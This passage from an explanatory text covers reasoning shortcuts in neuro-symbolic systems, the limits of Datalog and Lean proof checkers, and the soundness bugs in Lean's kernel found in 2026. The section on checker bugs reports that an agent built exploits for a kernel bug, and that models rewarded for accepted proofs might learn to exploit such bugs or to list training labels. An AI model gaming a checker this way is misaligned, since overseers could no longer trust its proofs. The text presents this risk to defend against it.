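Renaming needs no new data, but it catches only answers that depend on names. A list of detailed descriptions still passes, and so does a rule that fits by coincidence, such as "long." Some answers that Helff and colleagues counted as solved may therefore still differ from the hidden rule. Many rule learners prevent lists of names more simply, with a language bias that keeps names out of the rules.

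Negative examples expose rules that are too general, and one would have exposed the faulty simplification in ALBI's points-to task. The most useful negative examples differ from a positive example in a single relevant property. In its first five levels, SLR-Bench creates such examples automatically by changing only the properties that the hidden rule uses. With real data, nobody knows the rule, so someone has to guess which properties matter. Negative examples cannot expose a rule that only lists the positive trains, because it never covers any other train.

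A small number of new random cases can expose all four mistakes. If a user chooses a rule first and then tests it on 59 new cases, a rule with an error rate above 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. This number doesn't depend on how many rules the learner considered earlier. But if the user tries 20 rules on the same new cases and keeps one that passes, the number needed rises to 117. The new cases must also come from the setting where the system will be used. For example, more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia.

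Experts can catch mistakes that don't show up in the data, as they did with the asthma rule. But an expert who sees only one rule can't tell which others fit equally well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that showing practitioners a single model is often not enough, because equally accurate models can disagree about many individual cases. Some programs list all the nearly equally good rule sets, but according to *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026), they scale poorly as the number of candidate rules grows.

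Experts can choose between rival rules without reading them all. A program can find a case on which the rules disagree, such as train 5, so that the expert has to judge only that case. The expert's answer decides between r1 and r2. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining rules, seven answers are enough to narrow 100 rules to one.

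## What does a proof checker leave unchecked?

A proof checker doesn't test the facts a proof starts from, so a proof can pass even when those facts are false. An expert who settles the direction of train 5 helps a learner choose the right rule, but that doesn't ensure that the facts the rule is applied to are true. A failed search for a proof also doesn't show that a statement doesn't follow. Finally, a checker can check only what its language can express, and it may have bugs.

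### Facts that a network misreads

In many neuro-symbolic systems, a neural network reads facts from an image, and rules derive the answer from them. Labeling every fact in the training images is expensive, so developers usually label only the answers. A network trained this way can learn to misread images in a way that still leads to the right answers. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied this problem, which they call a reasoning shortcut, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

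Suppose each image shows two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right:

| True digits | Correct label | Digits the network reads | Label from those digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
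| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

For the second row, the system's proof is:

```
fact         first(1)       false, the first digit is 0
fact         second(0)      false, the second digit is 1
rule         label(1) :- first(1), second(0)
conclusion   label(1)       correct
```

The rule is correct and the step is valid, so a checker that has these facts accepts the proof. More training data would not help, because the table already includes every possible case.

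Marconato and colleagues show how to count the readings that fit the training labels:

$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}$$

Here g stands for the true digits, α(g) for the digits the network reads, and β for the rules that turn digits into a label. One of the readings counted is correct, and all the others are shortcuts. For the two digits, the count depends on how the network reads them and on whether it also has to learn a second label, "and", which is 1 only if both digits are 1:

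| How the network reads the digits | Exclusive-or only | Exclusive-or and "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 16 | 4 |
| One at a time, always in the same way | 2 | 1 |

The two readings in the bottom row are the correct one and the swap. The second label rules out the swap, because a network that reads two 0s as two 1s computes "and" as 1 instead of 0.

Marconato and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three bits. They trained three types of system on all eight combinations until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each type. Every one of these models had learned a shortcut. When the network had to read each bit separately, none did. (With three bits, swapping every 0 and 1 would reverse the label, so a network that reads all the bits in the same way can't use that shortcut.)

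Reading digits separately was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In another test, systems learned to add two digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, with both digits even or both odd. One type of system scored 99.3% on the sums but 0.2% on the digits. Labeling some of the digits helped little by itself, but combining the labels with two other remedies raised the digit score above 96% for two types of system and to only 47% for the third. Adding a second task helped more in a separate test, where systems that learned sums and products together scored at least 98% on the digits.

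The same problem occurs with real images. Marconato and colleagues trained a system to choose a car's actions from photographs of traffic, using 21 yes-or-no facts about each scene. It scored 71% on the actions and 39% on the facts. When training included labels for the facts, the score on the facts rose to 61% and the score on the actions fell to 68%.

A shortcut can become dangerous when someone reuses the network with other rules. A car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights can treat every pedestrian as a red light and still stop whenever it should. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if the same network drives an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance could drive at people in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not help, because it would cover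 only what the network labels "pedestrian".

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that labels for the answers alone are not generally enough to identify the correct facts. The most direct remedy is to test the network's facts separately, on images that come with the correct facts. One image labeled 0 is enough to reveal the swap. For less systematic errors, the calculation from the previous section applies. A network that misreads more than 5% of the facts has less than a 5% chance of reading 59 randomly chosen ones correctly.

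When the facts come from a register, a proof at least shows which entries it depends on. Someone who disputes that Ann is Carl's grandparent has to check only two entries.

### Showing that something does not follow

If a program finds no derivation, it may just have stopped too early. The complete list of consequences described in the section on auditable reasoning would show whether a derivation exists, but it can be far longer than necessary.

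Suppose a database lists the roads among 1,000 towns on an island and 1,000 on the mainland, and two rules define a route:

```
route(X, Y) :- road(X, Y)
route(X, Z) :- route(X, Y), road(Y, Z)
```

If the roads connect all the towns on each side, two million route statements follow. To show that no route from the island to the mainland follows, it is enough to give a certificate of 2,000 marks, one labeling each town "island" or "mainland", and check that every road joins two towns with the same mark. The set of all routes between towns with the same mark then satisfies both rules and contains no crossing.

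This works because a statement with a valid proof belongs to every collection of statements that includes the facts and satisfies the rules, as Tantow and colleagues proved for Datalog. One such collection that lacks the statement therefore shows that no proof exists. A short description like the town marks doesn't always exist, and when it does, somebody has to find it.

### Missing facts and rules with exceptions

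The certificate shows that no crossing follows from the list of roads. Whether there is no crossing at all depends on whether the list is complete. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that doesn't follow from the database is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a complete timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but it can be dangerous for medical records. Take this rule:

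```
give_penicillin(X) :- infection(X), not allergic(X)
```

Ben has an infection. What follows depends on the records and the assumption:

| What the records contain | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is allergic | no penicillin from this rule | no penicillin from this rule |
| Ben is not allergic | give penicillin | give penicillin |
| nothing about allergies | give penicillin | no conclusion |

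In the last row, Ben may have arrived unconscious, so nobody could ask him about allergies. A closed-world system still has a valid derivation for giving him penicillin. A safer rule would require a positive fact, such as `tested_not_allergic(X)`. The hospital could also declare which of its lists are complete. Its list of current patients is probably complete, but its list of their allergies probably isn't.

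Adding facts to a database does not invalidate a plain Datalog proof, but it can invalidate a proof that uses rules with exceptions. A proof that relies on "not allergic" can become invalid as soon as an allergy appears in the records, so an auditor needs the database as it was when the proof was produced. The checker also needs a certificate for each "not", like the one for the routes.

Some rules with "not" don't even have a definite meaning:

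```
on_call(ann) :- not on_call(bob)
on_call(bob) :- not on_call(ann)
```

Either Ann or Bob is on call, but nothing determines which. The usual remedy is to forbid a relation from depending on its own negation. A program can then work out the relations in layers, finishing each relation before any rule uses its negation. The Datalog that Tantow and colleagues formalized has no "not", so their checker would need an extension to verify proofs that use negation.

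### What the rule language can express

Datalog can't create new names, so the number of possible statements is finite. With ten two-argument relations and 1,000 names, there are ten million. A program that keeps applying the rules must eventually stop finding new statements, and it can then determine whether a given statement follows.

A bank that rewrites its lending rules in Datalog might want to know whether every refusal under the new rules would also be a refusal under the old ones, whatever the applicants' data. Tantow and colleagues note that this problem, called query containment, is undecidable for Datalog. The bank can compare decisions on its past cases and can sometimes find a proof for its particular rules, but no method works for all Datalog rules.

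Datalog also can't state that every person has a parent without naming the parent. Existential rules can:

$$person(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,\big(parent(y,x) \wedge person(y)\big)$$

From the fact that Ann is a person, this rule yields an unnamed parent, then that parent's parent, and so on. The standard procedure for such rules is called the chase. *The Chase in Lean* (Gerlach, 2026) explains that it is sound and complete but may never terminate. The chase eventually finds a proof if a statement follows, but it may run forever if the statement doesn't.

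A certificate can sometimes still show that a statement doesn't follow. For "Ann is a doctor", it can be an imaginary world in which Ann is the only person and is her own parent. The world is absurd, but the rule holds in it and Ann isn't a doctor.

No type of certificate can cover every case. If one did, a program could go through all possible texts in order and test each one both as a proof and as a certificate. It would always finish, so it would decide a problem that is known to be undecidable. Richer languages have the same limit:

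| Language | Something it can express | Can a program always tell whether a statement follows? | Can a program check a finished proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog | ancestors any number of generations back | yes | yes |
| Existential rules | every person has a parent | no | yes |
| First-order logic | free use of "or", "not" and "every" | no | yes |
| Lean | most of mathematics | no | yes |

This favors the simplest language that can express the rules when a system has to answer every question, including with "no". A richer language is less of a drawback if people only need proofs of positive answers, as in most of mathematics.

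### Probabilities and degrees of belief

Ordinary rules have no way to say that a conclusion is 70% likely. Attaching a number to each proof doesn't solve this, because the probability of a conclusion depends on all its proofs and how they overlap. Suppose a message can arrive by cable or by radio, and both need the same server:

```
delivered :- server, cable
delivered :- server, radio
```

If each of the three parts works with probability ½, independently of the others, each proof has a probability of ¼. Treating the two proofs as independent gives the message about a 44% chance of arriving. The correct figure is 37.5%, because the message arrives only when the server and at least one of the cable and the radio work, which happens in three of the eight equally likely combinations.

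With 100 uncertain facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. Specialized programs can often count the relevant ones without listing them, and *count-catcher* (2026) turns certificates for such counts into Lean theorems. A checker can then confirm the count, but not that the server works half the time or that its failures are independent of the cable's.

Lean can at least make such assumptions explicit. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that Lean's kernel certifies that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A theorem can state that the message arrives with probability 37.5% if the three parts each work independently with probability ½, but an engineer still has to measure how often the parts fail.

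Scores that aren't probabilities are harder to interpret. Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and one common version computes "and" by multiplying the degrees. If A has degree 0.5, "A and A" has degree 0.25, although the two statements mean the same thing. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues warn that fuzzy versions of logically equivalent constraints can differ in this way, and note that probabilistic logic doesn't have this problem. A fuzzy degree, like the soft-matching scores described earlier, can be computed correctly without measuring how likely the conclusion is to be true.

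### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make its kernel accept false theorems. The July 22 release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), credit Patrick Hulin, helped by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the first. Only a deliberately deceptive program could exploit that bug, and it didn't affect people who used comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

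The second bug did affect them, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). It came to light through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was produced with AI assistance, on July 25, and Lean accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported that on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour later. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from an account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect.

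The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. It didn't have Lean's bug but had an unrelated one, and a fix for that had come out a week before the report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. De Moura concluded that independent checkers still work, since it took two different bugs to fool both, but that users need current versions of each.

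The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists three further soundness bugs and a possible fourth. Its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, lists three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models. One of the resulting false proofs also passed nanoda.

According to the September notes, those three bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources. A mathematician writing an ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. But an OpenAI agent built two separate exploits for one of the September bugs, and a language model rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to use such a bug without anyone intending it, much as some models learned to list train labels. It therefore makes sense to treat AI-written proofs as untrusted, even if the developer is honest.

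These bugs are weak evidence against the famous proofs from the fall. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months after the September release. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, so if that proof is false, all three must have wrongly accepted it.

A second checker helps most when it is developed independently of the first. The checker lean4lean, which is written in Lean, shared the bug behind the Collatz disproof because its programmers had carried over the relevant part of the official kernel.

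### Checkers that someone has proved correct

Another remedy is to prove the checker correct, as Tantow and colleagues did for Datalog. Such a proof could still rest on a wrong definition of what it means for a statement to follow. They define this in two ways, one using proofs and the other using collections of statements, and prove that the definitions agree. This helps guard against the error, because a mistake in either definition would probably have made their agreement unprovable.

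Verified checkers seem more reliable in practice. *count-catcher* compares two existing programs that check counting certificates. On one set of test cases, the verified program reported the right count every time, and the unverified one got seven wrong. *Keel* (2026) is a verified checker for the Linux operating system, which must check that small programs are safe before running them. The project proved that the checker accepts only sound certificates and that its time and memory use grow at most linearly. It also confirmed bugs in the code of BCF, an earlier system of this kind.

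Both the Datalog checker and *Keel* depend on Lean, because Lean checked their correctness proofs. A bug in Lean's kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, though an accidental error would have to be of the kind the bug lets through. The checker also runs as compiled code, so a compiler fault could affect its results too. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) states openly that its main proof relies on Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library as well as the kernel. In a toy example, a fault in this extra software led Lean to accept a contradiction, so the project produced a second proof in which the kernel does every check.

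Such assumptions can't be eliminated entirely. According to POPL's abstract for a January talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), nobody had yet formalized the proof that Lean's logic is sound. Even a formalized proof would rest on other assumptions, because Gödel proved that a consistent logic this strong can't prove its own consistency.

Datalog is in a better position than Lean because its logic is much simpler. In Tantow and colleagues' checker, the function that matches a step to a rule is only a few lines long. An organization that relies on learned Datalog rules could have two teams write checkers separately and run every proof through both.

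### One answer or the whole system

A checked proof covers only one answer, but many requirements for a system apply across all its answers. For example, a bank's system could attach a valid proof to every refusal and still lose applications, take a year to reply, or use one applicant's data in another's case.

A checker can guarantee one property of the whole system if nothing can bypass it. If the bank's software sends a refusal only after the checker has accepted its proof, every refusal sent has a valid proof, even if the program that wrote it is unreliable. Someone then has to verify only the checker and the code that sends the letters. But this design can't ensure that an applicant gets a reply, since a system that never sends anything would also meet the guarantee. *Keel* is designed for a similar role in Linux, where it would help decide which programs may run.

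Verifying everything a program does takes far more work. Google DeepMind recently did this for the encryption code of the messaging app Signal (Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). The team and its AI agents first wrote a formal description of how the processor and operating system behave. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million to show that the compiled program's instructions behave as described. People had to review about 1% of the code.

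Even then, a proof guarantees only what the specification states. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz notes that somebody has to write down how a program should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything users will do. *Who Watches the Watchers* examines lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. Testing found two bugs outside the code that the proofs covered, one in a part without a specification and the other in the software that runs Lean programs.

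For a neural network, even writing the specification may be impossible, because nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian. Proofs about large networks also take a lot of computation. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* discusses a method that was already computationally demanding for toy networks and argues that it would take too much computation for real ones. The monotonic networks described earlier are a partial exception, since a few small tests can prove that such a network follows a given rule on every possible dataset. However, those networks start from facts that are already in symbols, and if another network reads the facts from images, the proof doesn't cover that network's mistakes.
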